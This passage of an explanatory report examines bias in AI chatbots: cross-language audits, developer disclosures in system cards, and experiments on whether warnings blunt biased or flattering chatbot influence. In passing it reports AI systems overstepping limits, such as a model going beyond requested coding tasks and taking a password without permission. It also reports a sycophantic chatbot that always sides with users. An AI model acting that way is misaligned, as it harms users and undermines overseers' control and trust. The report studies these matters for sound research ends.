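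The researchers also couldn't see why Rufus failed. To test more prompts, they built a copy using GPT-4o mini and instructions that a website attributed to Rufus. They couldn't verify that the instructions were real. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. But it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers couldn't use it to check whether answers were correct.

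Audits can also compare how models perform in different languages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for two weeks in February 2026: GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, and Gemini 3 Pro and Flash. Each day the researchers turned new BBC stories in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish into multiple-choice questions in the same language, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Accuracy was between 89% and 91% in five of the languages but only 79% in Hindi, where every model scored lowest.

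The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they often found the wrong source. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. This suggests a fault in how they search, although Suzgun and colleagues could see only the citations, not the searches. The BBC may also let some companies' software read its site more freely than others', which would affect the ranking of the models.

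The Hindi questions came from different stories than the English ones and may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap. An auditor could rule this out only by asking the same questions in every language, but many of those questions would then be about events that the local press had barely covered. Whatever the cause, Hindi speakers who ask about local news get worse answers.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six consumer chatbots matching questions in English and Spanish about how to vote in ten American states, and collected 2,400 answers (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). The six included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models did notably worse in Spanish, according to the institute's news item *NBC, NYT, POLITICO and more feature ISD's report on AI chatbot responses* (2026).

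Education may matter as well as language. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) describes an experiment that added short user biographies to test questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all did worse when the biography described someone with little education or poor English, and worst when it described someone with both. Those models are now old, and few users give a biography before asking a science question.

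The choice of signal can reverse the result, as it did in Tonneau and colleagues' tests of legal advice. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American English instead, they almost never refused, but their text on subjects such as politics and religion was more negative. An auditor who tested only one of these signals would have found the models either too cautious or not cautious enough.

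Personalisation is harder still to test from outside, because an auditor's new account has no history. CyberScoop reported that the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, tried to get round this when it tested election answers from Google's AI. It compared private browsing sessions with accounts that had a history of visiting election-sceptical websites. This is a sensible experiment, but a few invented histories can't represent the information a chatbot stores about millions of people.

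Audits also go out of date. Fortune (2025) described an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 American election. The models' associations with the candidates shifted during the campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers couldn't tell whether the news had caused this, but a developer could at least have checked whether it had updated the model that week.

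### How public chat logs help and mislead

Researchers can find realistic requests in public collections of conversations, such as WildChat and ShareLM. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used both in *Lost in Translation* to find out whether people who write weaker English get worse answers. They saw from the logs that people very often ask for help with writing, which they could not have learned from a standard set of exam questions.

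But the logs don't contain the same request in both good and bad English, so the researchers took real Chinese requests and had a language model translate each one into English at different levels of skill. They separately varied content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling) on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models.

The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to reproduce poor organisation and limited vocabulary. On most of the scales, each extra point raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. Making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21, so the effect isn't trivial for someone weak on several scales at once. It also disadvantages people who use a chatbot precisely because they find it hard to write good English.

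Some of this effect may not be bias. The lowest content score was meant for prompts whose ideas were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", and even a fair assistant would struggle with such a request. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, but better grammar went with slightly worse answers. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings.

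Logs can mislead in other ways. People who share their conversations may differ from those who don't, and may leave out the most sensitive ones. Zhou and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation and replayed the requests on open-weight models rather than the commercial products most people use. Auditors can use logs to decide what to ask, but they still have to put those questions to the current product to find out how it behaves.

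### Should researchers have a right of access?

Many of these gaps exist because the company has information the auditor lacks. Companies sometimes share it voluntarily, but *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't rely on this. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, when social media companies were starting to open their data to outsiders. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on Facebook and Instagram.

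In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platforms' data. Belli thinks the case for outside auditing is at least as strong for chatbots, because they are harder to study. Anyone can look at public posts on a social network, but only the user and the company can see a chat. Without the company's help, researchers have to ask users to donate their conversations, which is slow.

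Raman and colleagues also want a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for auditors who might otherwise be sued for testing a product. In the Rufus audit, Harvey and colleagues used only questions suggested by Amazon, didn't try to extract private information, and reported that they had broken no terms of use as far as they knew. An auditor looking for worse failures would have to test more aggressively, and might need that protection. But it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the findings, since a chatbot's owner has no general duty to answer an auditor's questions.

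The most serious objection to access is privacy, since removing names doesn't make a detailed confession anonymous. Raman and colleagues add that in countries with weak oversight, a government could use demands for transparency to increase surveillance.

This is a strong argument against handing over conversations, but much of the most useful access doesn't require them. A company could give approved researchers test accounts in which they can set the chatbot's memory, choose the model version and send thousands of requests. It could also tell them when it changes the model and roughly what people use the chatbot for. For questions that require real conversations, researchers could write the test, and the company could run it and return only totals. Researchers would have to trust the company to run the test properly, so a regulator might need to check a sample.

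Companies also object that access would expose trade secrets. This objection is more convincing for a system's internal design than for its answers, which any customer can already see. Raman and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive business information through regulators or certification bodies instead of publishing it. The public could then learn that a chatbot serves Hindi speakers badly without seeing how its search engine works.

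Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones, and the sliding scale that Raman and colleagues propose for other duties would also suit access. Under the present arrangement, the burden falls on the auditors, who typed 720 questions about jackets and coffee makers into a phone.

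## What do developers disclose about known biases?

Users and outside auditors can't find most statistical bias themselves, so they depend on what developers disclose. Developers give the most detail to researchers and the least to chat users, who have the least chance of noticing a bias unaided.

### What users and teachers see

For years, the line under ChatGPT's text box has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic and Google have put similar lines under theirs. These notices concern accuracy and don't mention bias. Users can often check whether an answer is accurate, but they mostly can't check whether it is biased.

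Users who want to know more have to look for it themselves. OpenAI has a short, fairly frank help-centre page called *Is ChatGPT biased?*, where it admits that the model is "skewed towards Western views and performs best in English" and that the company has tested some of its safeguards only in English. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT may reinforce a user's strong political opinions by agreeing with them, and that it may unfairly judge students learning English as a second language. It advises teachers to review ChatGPT's output carefully and to use its faults in lessons, for example by asking a student to analyse a slanted essay ChatGPT wrote.

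The warning about second-language students is the most useful part of the help page, because a teacher can act on it by not letting ChatGPT mark those students' essays. But OpenAI doesn't say how much lower the marks might be or which version of the model it means. The page also doesn't mention the effect of users' names, which OpenAI had studied across millions of chats and published in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024). A teacher who read only the help page wouldn't learn that requests for stories had produced some of the highest rates of gender stereotypes.

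OpenAI sounds more confident in *Intellectual freedom by design*, which says that ChatGPT "should be objective by default", especially on political and cultural questions. A company can hold that goal and admit that it hasn't reached it, but someone who reads only about the goal may mistake it for a description of the product.

### What deployers see

Deployers can do more with a warning than users can. In its guidance on Gemini products, Google Cloud usefully tells them that most of its benchmarks, "including all of the fairness evaluations", are in American English. It also warns that language models can amplify the biases in their training data and may serve some users less well than others.

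A bank in Mexico can infer from this that Google's fairness results don't cover its customers' language, and that it needs to run its own tests in Spanish. Without the admission, the bank might have assumed that a good result in English would carry over. The guidance would be even more useful if Google said which users received worse service in its tests, and how much worse.

Google also publishes a model card, a short technical document, with each Gemini model. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind writes that these cards are meant to provide "essential information", including known limitations, and hopes that a fuller card will help developers who build on the model. Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash for the known limitations of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots. This avoids repetition, but a robot that has to interpret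 what it sees could plausibly have biases that a chatbot doesn't.

### Where model cards came from

Fairness was one of the main reasons for inventing model cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked developers to publish one or two pages with each model, explaining what it was for and how well it worked for different groups. One of their sample cards was for a program that detects smiles in photographs. It gave error rates by age and sex, so prospective users could quickly see that the program was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups as smiling.

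A small table can cover most of what matters about a smile detector, because it does only one thing. A chatbot has thousands of uses, too many to report an error rate for each on two pages. Developers have responded with much longer documents, often called system cards, in which fairness is one of many subjects.

In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on their most powerful new models. According to Fortune (2025), the reports were supposed to discuss "the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias", but Fortune found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

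When the card appeared, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston criticised it in Fortune. He thought the delay and the missing results suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety testing before the release. He said Google might instead have decided to hold back results until a model was available to all its users, since it was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview". In either case, people were using the model before they could read about its limits.

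Disclosure in general seems to have got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI developers on how much they make public. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because some of the questions and companies had changed. One of the areas developers disclosed least about was how people use their models and what effects this has, which readers need to know to judge whether a bias matters. IBM scored 95, so a commercial company can disclose far more than most do.

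### Bias in the 2026 system cards

The only bias test in OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 compares answers to male and female names. OpenAI describes the test in less than a page and reports the scores only in a chart, without commenting on them. It also directs readers to the wrong chart, one from the section on factual errors.

OpenAI doesn't say which languages the test used, and it reports no measurement of bias in live conversations. The card also reports that the flagship model scored 98% on a test of avoiding hateful content. Avoiding hateful content is different from avoiding bias, because a model can be polite and still suggest lower salaries to women.

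OpenAI gives no advice after the bias score in its GPT-5.6 system card. Elsewhere in the card, it tells people to supervise the model on long coding tasks because the model sometimes goes beyond what they asked for. So a system card can include practical advice when the developer thinks users need it.

The card for GPT-6 Astra has no bias section, and neither do the appendices OpenAI later added on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a set of always-on agents called dots. OpenAI explains in the card why it retired several other tests, for example because recent models do too well on them, but it doesn't explain what happened to the name test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important facts about Astra's safety, and none concerns bias.

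OpenAI may still run the name test privately. But a customer who moves from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra can't tell from the models' cards whether gender stereotypes have become more or less common. OpenAI also signed the 2023 pledge, which covered this kind of model, although it's unclear how far companies still feel bound by it.

OpenAI's own practice suggests that bias can be worth reporting even if it is now rare. For the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It found 34 possible cases (0.063%) and described four of them in the card. Harmful gender stereotypes could be about as common, since their net rate in random chats was below 0.1% in OpenAI's 2024 study. Severity is a better reason than rarity for not reporting bias, since taking someone's password without permission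 is worse than writing one stereotyped story, but a small bias in salary advice can also cost people a lot of money.

The Astra card also shows how OpenAI could keep publishing new findings about bias after release. OpenAI already monitors Astra for unauthorised actions after release, and business customers can set up automatic alerts about their own accounts. OpenAI also updated the card on three days in the card's first month, correcting some health scores and adding new material.

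Anthropic gives the subject more space, with about six pages on bias and integrity in the card for Claude Sonnet 5. These include separate parts on political even-handedness, elections and the BBQ benchmark. BBQ covers nine kinds of social difference, including age, disability, religion and race, so it includes many people whom OpenAI's name test leaves out. However, it was written for American English, and the evidence on benchmarks gives little reason to think that a good score predicts fair treatment in real use.

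The word "bias" can mislead users when a developer uses it in a narrow sense. When Anthropic published its political test in 2025, it called political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias in Claude". A recruiter who heard that Claude had done well on a test of bias might not realise that the test was about Republicans and Democrats.

### Rewriting a score as a notice

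Suppose a school wants its pupils to use GPT-5.6 for writing, and the model scores 0.2% on the chart in the card. If 15 girls and 15 boys each send five requests a week for 36 weeks, pairing each answer to a girl with an answer to a boy gives 2,700 pairs. The teacher could expect about five more stereotyped pairs than reversed ones over the year. At 2%, a rate GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded when users asked for stories, the difference would be 54 pairs.

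A notice for the teacher might read:

> This chatbot sometimes answers girls and boys differently in ways that follow harmful stereotypes. We expect about two extra cases in every 1,000 pairs of answers, and more when pupils ask for stories. We recommend asking pupils to leave out their names and turning off the chatbot's memory. We advise against using it to mark the work of pupils who are learning English.

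A teacher could follow this, but the GPT-5.6 card doesn't contain enough information to write it. The claim about stories comes from the study of older models, and the advice about pupils learning English comes from the help page. Leaving out names should help, since the test changes only the names, but OpenAI doesn't report whether pupils' interests or writing style would still reveal their sex.

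| What the teacher needs to know | What the bias section of the GPT-5.6 card provides |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are worst? | One score for all tasks together |
| Which pupils does it affect? | A comparison of male and female names only |
| What does a biased answer look like? | No examples |
| How common is it in ordinary use? | The test score divided by ten |
| Does it happen in other languages? | No information |
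| What would reduce it? | No advice |

OpenAI could probably supply most of these facts. It has more than 600 prompts and their answers, so it could group them by task and publish a few typical pairs. It could also run the test again in Spanish or, as it did in 2024, with names typical of different racial groups.

For a recruiter, the most important fact is what the test leaves out:

> This score measures how the model treats its users, not how it treats job applicants. To check for bias before using the model to rank applicants, you can compare its rankings of matching résumés under different names.

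Without this notice, a recruiter might see a score of 0.2%, conclude that the model had passed a fairness test, and use the model to screen applicants, a use the test didn't examine.

Some scores are easier to turn into a notice for users. Llama 4 scored 66% on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, so a notice could tell a teacher preparing a class debate that the model helped the two sides unequally in about a third of cases, and suggest comparing the two sets of arguments before handing them out. The score doesn't show which side usually got worse help, which the teacher would also want to know.

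### Why do developers disclose so little?

Even when developers report rates in good faith, the figures can be hard to compare because measurement methods change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies might break the company's rules on harassment. In July, the card for GPT-5.6 forecast a rate of 0.0086%, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. But OpenAI had changed its method in between, and when it tested both models in the same way, it found no significant change in harassment.

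GPT-5.5's score for avoiding hateful content rose from 0.868 in its own system card to 1.000 in the next one. OpenAI had explained that the low score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. Measures of bias are probably less settled than measures of hateful content, and a developer may fear that people will misread whatever it publishes. It should still publish its results, explain its method, and repeat old tests alongside new ones.

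Legal risk may also discourage disclosure. A company that publishes a figure for a bias will find it hard to deny later that it knew about the bias, and under American product law this knowledge can help create a duty to warn. A lawyer might therefore prefer a general statement that the model "is not free from biases". This is partly a guess about motives, since companies rarely explain what they leave out. Withholding test results also protects a company only partly, because a court can order it to hand them over.

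A developer that publishes a bias score takes a commercial risk, because it invites criticism that a silent competitor avoids. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had cut political bias by about 30%, Windows Central asked in the headline of *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* whether 30% was enough.

But commercial and political pressure can also encourage disclosure, and developers seem to disclose most about the biases that powerful people complain about. Anthropic published its comparison even though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher than its own models. At the time, the Trump administration was attacking what it called "woke AI", so Anthropic had good reason to advertise its efforts. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had rewritten Claude's standing instructions to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. Political pressure may also help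 explain why OpenAI estimated political bias in live traffic but published no similar estimate for race.

Long documents make the problem worse. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Its reviewer reads these cards regularly and now concentrates on what has changed since the last one. A head teacher choosing a chatbot is unlikely to read 200 pages to find the few that concern pupils.

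The length of these documents helps explain why readers miss information about bias. Developers probably leave it out more because of their priorities than because of length, since documents that long have room for another page. In the GPT-5.6 card, the chapter on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks starts on the same page as the chapter on bias and runs for more than 45 pages. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It is reasonable to give such risks more space than stereotypes in fairy tales.

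But a developer could inform teachers without taking space from those subjects. It could keep the long card for specialists and publish a separate page for each common use, such as teaching or recruitment, roughly as long as Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Most of the work would be finding the facts missing from the table above, which the developer can do once, on behalf of all the schools that use its model.

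## Do warnings protect the people who read biased text?

If a developer did write that notice for the school, the teacher would know about the bias, but pupils who read the notice might be influenced by the chatbot's answers just as much as before. Researchers have tested warnings mostly on political opinions. Some warnings cut a chatbot's influence by a quarter or more, while others made no detectable difference. Warnings worked most clearly when a chatbot was arguing against something people already believed. None of these experiments tested a warning about a small statistical bias, such as slightly lower salary suggestions for women.

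### How far people follow a biased model

Readers have little need for warnings unless biased output influences them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States screen applicants for 16 jobs. For each job, a participant saw five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who picked only qualified candidates had to favour one group.

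For high-status jobs, participants who saw no AI recommendations picked a White majority 49% of the time. The rate rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates. The researchers also simulated a milder bias, at rates they had measured in three real models. With this milder bias, the AI favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

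Employers often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

Biased models can also change political decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as mayor and divide a city's budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They then discussed their budgets with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more.

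### Warnings that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings about a biased writing assistant in a March 2026 *Science Advances* study. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words at a time, all in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Afterwards, the opinions of the people who saw suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. For another group, reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

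The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured everyone's opinions weeks in advance. They warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others about it right after, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. Because participants were split among at least four groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, though probably not a large one.

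It is unclear how specific the warning was. Dolan writes that it was explicitly about the tool's bias, while Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares it to ChatGPT's standard notice about mistakes.

Warnings also did little to reduce the influence of flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Such flattery resembles one of the faults in OpenAI's political test, amplifying the user's slant, though it isn't a bias between groups.

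One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no measurable effect. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot a little less and see it as less objective. The largest drop in trust was 0.18 standard deviations, so about 57% of the people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw that one. But neither of the stronger banners clearly changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

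The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. Their results can't rule out an effect of up to about 0.2 on people's belief that they were right, so the stronger banners may have helped slightly. The experiment also had no group with a chatbot that disagreed with people, so it doesn't show how much influence the banners could have prevented. Ibrahim and colleagues rely instead on earlier work in which flattering AI made people less willing to repair their relationships.

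### Warnings that helped

The best evidence for warnings comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's minds about housing policy. In the other, Grok 4.5 did the same on one of 15 political questions. The models nearly always argued against the person's existing view. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

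Orchinik and Rand report that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The absolute effect was modest, at about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so these figures imply a reduction of only about a quarter. The researchers calculated a percentage for each topic before averaging, which weights the topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than the fact that warnings helped.

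In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) also found that warnings can weaken a chatbot's influence, but in their experiment this was a bad thing. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that orthodox academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. They gave GPT-4.1 three exchanges to talk each person out of the belief and told it not to make up evidence.

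A quarter of the participants got no information beforehand. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased even though their designers try to make them balanced. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their party. Half of this last group also read about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

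Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general notice made no detectable difference. The partisan warnings reduced the fall to 0.93 points, or 0.86 with the material about Altman, making the chatbot 23% or 28% less persuasive. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who got the strongest warning. The partisan warnings therefore left more people believing something that most economists think is false.

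The researchers told Republicans that the model might lean left and Democrats that it might lean right, although everyone talked to the same model. The warnings reduced the model's influence on both parties, with no significant difference between them. Evidently, a warning can reduce a chatbot's influence even if it describes the chatbot inaccurately.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favourite food or holiday with the help of AI suggestions. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as religion and trust. The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions. On average, people who saw it took 20% less of their final text from the AI than people who didn't.

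The chart also led participants to write more distinctive text, but only when it showed the AI's values alone. The researchers had expected it to work better when it showed the participant's own values alongside the AI's.

Each group had only 34 to 40 people. Using less AI text also doesn't necessarily protect people's opinions. In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Most of the suggestions in Gao's experiment were neutral towards the values in the chart, so people were probably cutting back on AI text in general rather than picking out the biased parts.

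### Generic or specific?

Three of these teams published the wording of their warnings, which makes it possible to compare them.

| What the notice told people | Experiment | Change in the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| This chatbot is AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | None detected |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | Ibrahim and colleagues | None detected |
| AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
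| Its training data may tilt it against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 23% |
| The same, with details of Altman's politics | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 28% |
| People can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | Down about 46% |
| The same, with the side this model will take | Orchinik and Rand | Similar to the general warning |

DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that a warning has to be specific, but Orchinik and Rand found that a general one worked about as well. This is possibly because Orchinik and Rand's general warning mentioned manipulation, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's described bias as a remaining fault in a mostly helpful tool. People may resist more when they suspect a motive. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the experiments also differed in their topics and models.

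Orchinik and Rand's comparison of the two kinds of warning is also imprecise. In the experiment that included both, the general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Each estimate had a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the warnings.

The usual reminder under a chatbot's text box to check for mistakes is closer to the notices that failed, because it mentions neither a motive for bias nor its direction. A notice that a chatbot suggests lower salaries to women would give a direction, but the bias it described would be accidental. None of these experiments tested a warning like that.

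Such a notice could still help readers correct a biased number. Suppose a chatbot suggests asking for $97,000 when the user has a woman's name and $100,000 when the user has a man's. A woman who reads that women get suggestions about 3% lower can add $3,000, but if the notice says only that the chatbot may be biased, she can't tell whether to ask for more or less. Correcting a number doesn't require her to resist an argument, so experiments on persuasion may underestimate how much this kind of notice would help. But most biased answers contain no number to correct. For example, a girl who knows that the chatbot steers girls away from engineering still doesn't know which careers are missing from the list it gave her.

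A developer could instead show users a second answer, written as if for someone with a different name. None of these experiments tested this, and a single extra answer could mislead people. In the earlier "ECE" example, where women got education projects more often than men, a woman who saw one answer written for a woman and one written for a man would see no difference 48% of the time and the reverse of the real bias 16% of the time. Ten answers of each kind would show the bias more reliably, but few people would read them.

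### Does knowing more about bias help?

Schools and employers could also teach people about AI before they use it. Fisher and colleagues asked their participants whether they knew more about AI than the general population. Among Democrats, those who said yes moved less towards the conservative position on the topics conservatives usually support. Two of the budget results came close to statistical significance.

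This is weak evidence that education protects people. The participants rated their own knowledge, and those who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in many ways. The study also had a dozen chances to find an effect, because it covered two parties, two kinds of topic and four budget areas. Fisher and colleagues describe knowledge as a control variable, which shows whether knowledgeable people's opinions moved differently overall. That isn't quite the same as whether the bias affected them less. The researchers say these findings only suggest a hypothesis.

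A study by Puppart and Aru, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that a short lesson in AI literacy didn't stop people from relying too much on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. This evidence is indirect because the study concerns incorrect answers rather than biased ones.

Wilson and colleagues tried making people think about their own stereotypes by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening the résumés, while others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories, in this case race and social status. Employers already use similar tests in training. The University of Washington announced that "bias dropped 13%" when participants took the test first.

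Taking the test before screening résumés may have made people's choices less stereotyped in general, but the experiment doesn't show that it protected them from a biased AI. People who screened résumés first favoured White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones, and taking the test first reduced or reversed that difference. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the 13% is only a trend. That figure also combines trials with biased recommendations, fair recommendations and no recommendations.

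People might benefit more from a reminder as they make a decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide whether to grant parole. The researchers built the prisoners' profiles from the COMPAS records and gave the same criminal histories to black and white men and women. Every participant made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a graphic showing the AI's ethnic bias.

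When people saw the graphic, their decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. But their decisions were only marginally fairer than when they saw the recommendations without the graphic, so most of the improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. The researchers had also generated the bias figures at random, so the graphic didn't describe the recommendations people were getting. Seeing it may have made people slightly more careful, but the experiment can't show whether an accurate graphic would help them correct a biased recommendation.

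### Why might a warning fail?

An obvious explanation is that people don't notice the bias. About three-quarters of the people who used Williams-Ceci's writing assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. In Fisher's experiments, only 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias.

Telling people about the bias didn't solve the problem in Williams-Ceci's second experiment, which suggests that failing to notice bias is only part of it. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between people who spotted the bias and people who missed it, although their sample was too small to settle the question. In Wilson's experiment, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were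 about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than when they had no recommendations.

People may look out for familiar prejudices and miss other biases, which would make the familiar ones easier to resist. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues looked separately at participants who said that the AI's recommendations hadn't been important to their decisions. These participants' choices changed by only about 4 points on average when the AI followed common racial stereotypes to an extreme, but by about 49 points when it went just as far against them.

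Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan several ways in which writing could change an opinion without the writer noticing. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or work out what they think by reading their own essay. The AI's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations. If any of them is right, a warning that the AI is biased might not help much, because people end up responding partly to their own words.

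People also can't tell from a general notice which sentence to distrust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Martel and Rand in which fact-checkers' warning labels worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because those labels mark specific false content, and many cases of statistical bias, such as the "ECE" example, contain no false sentence to label.

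None of these experiments tested a warning attached to a particular biased sentence. Ibrahim's banner stayed on screen for the whole conversation, but it was the same for every reply. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a warning alongside each biased suggestion. A developer could attach one to an openly one-sided paragraph if it had a good enough classifier, but with the classifier in the earlier example, only about one warning in eleven would be correct.

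People probably also stop reading notices they see all the time. Someone who opens a chatbot five times a day sees the line under the text box about 1,800 times a year. Each experiment showed its warning in a single session, so none of them tested this explanation, and nobody knows whether Orchinik and Rand's warning would still work in its second month.

Ibrahim and colleagues add two explanations that they didn't test. People tend to believe that a bias affects others more than themselves, so they may accept that a chatbot flatters its users and still think it was right about their own quarrel. Flattery may also work through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Their labels made people trust the chatbot less but had no clear effect on how understood and cared for they felt.

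Whether people agreed with what they were told may partly explain the conflicting results. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand and by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people faced arguments they mostly disagreed with, and a warning gave them a reason to push back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. In Ibrahim's experiment, people heard that they had been right, which most people are happy to believe. If this explanation is correct, warnings will work worst for biases that users find agreeable, but nobody has yet compared the two situations in one experiment.

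### The cost of doubting good answers

When a warning works, it may also make people distrust sound answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, each of which moves someone's opinion by one point. Ninety are sound and ten are slanted. A warning that weakens every answer by 28% prevents 2.8 points of harm and loses about 25 points of benefit. Such a warning is worthwhile only if the slanted answers do more harm in total than the sound ones do good. A warning would do better if it made people doubt the slanted answers more than the sound ones, but a general warning doesn't tell them which answers are slanted.

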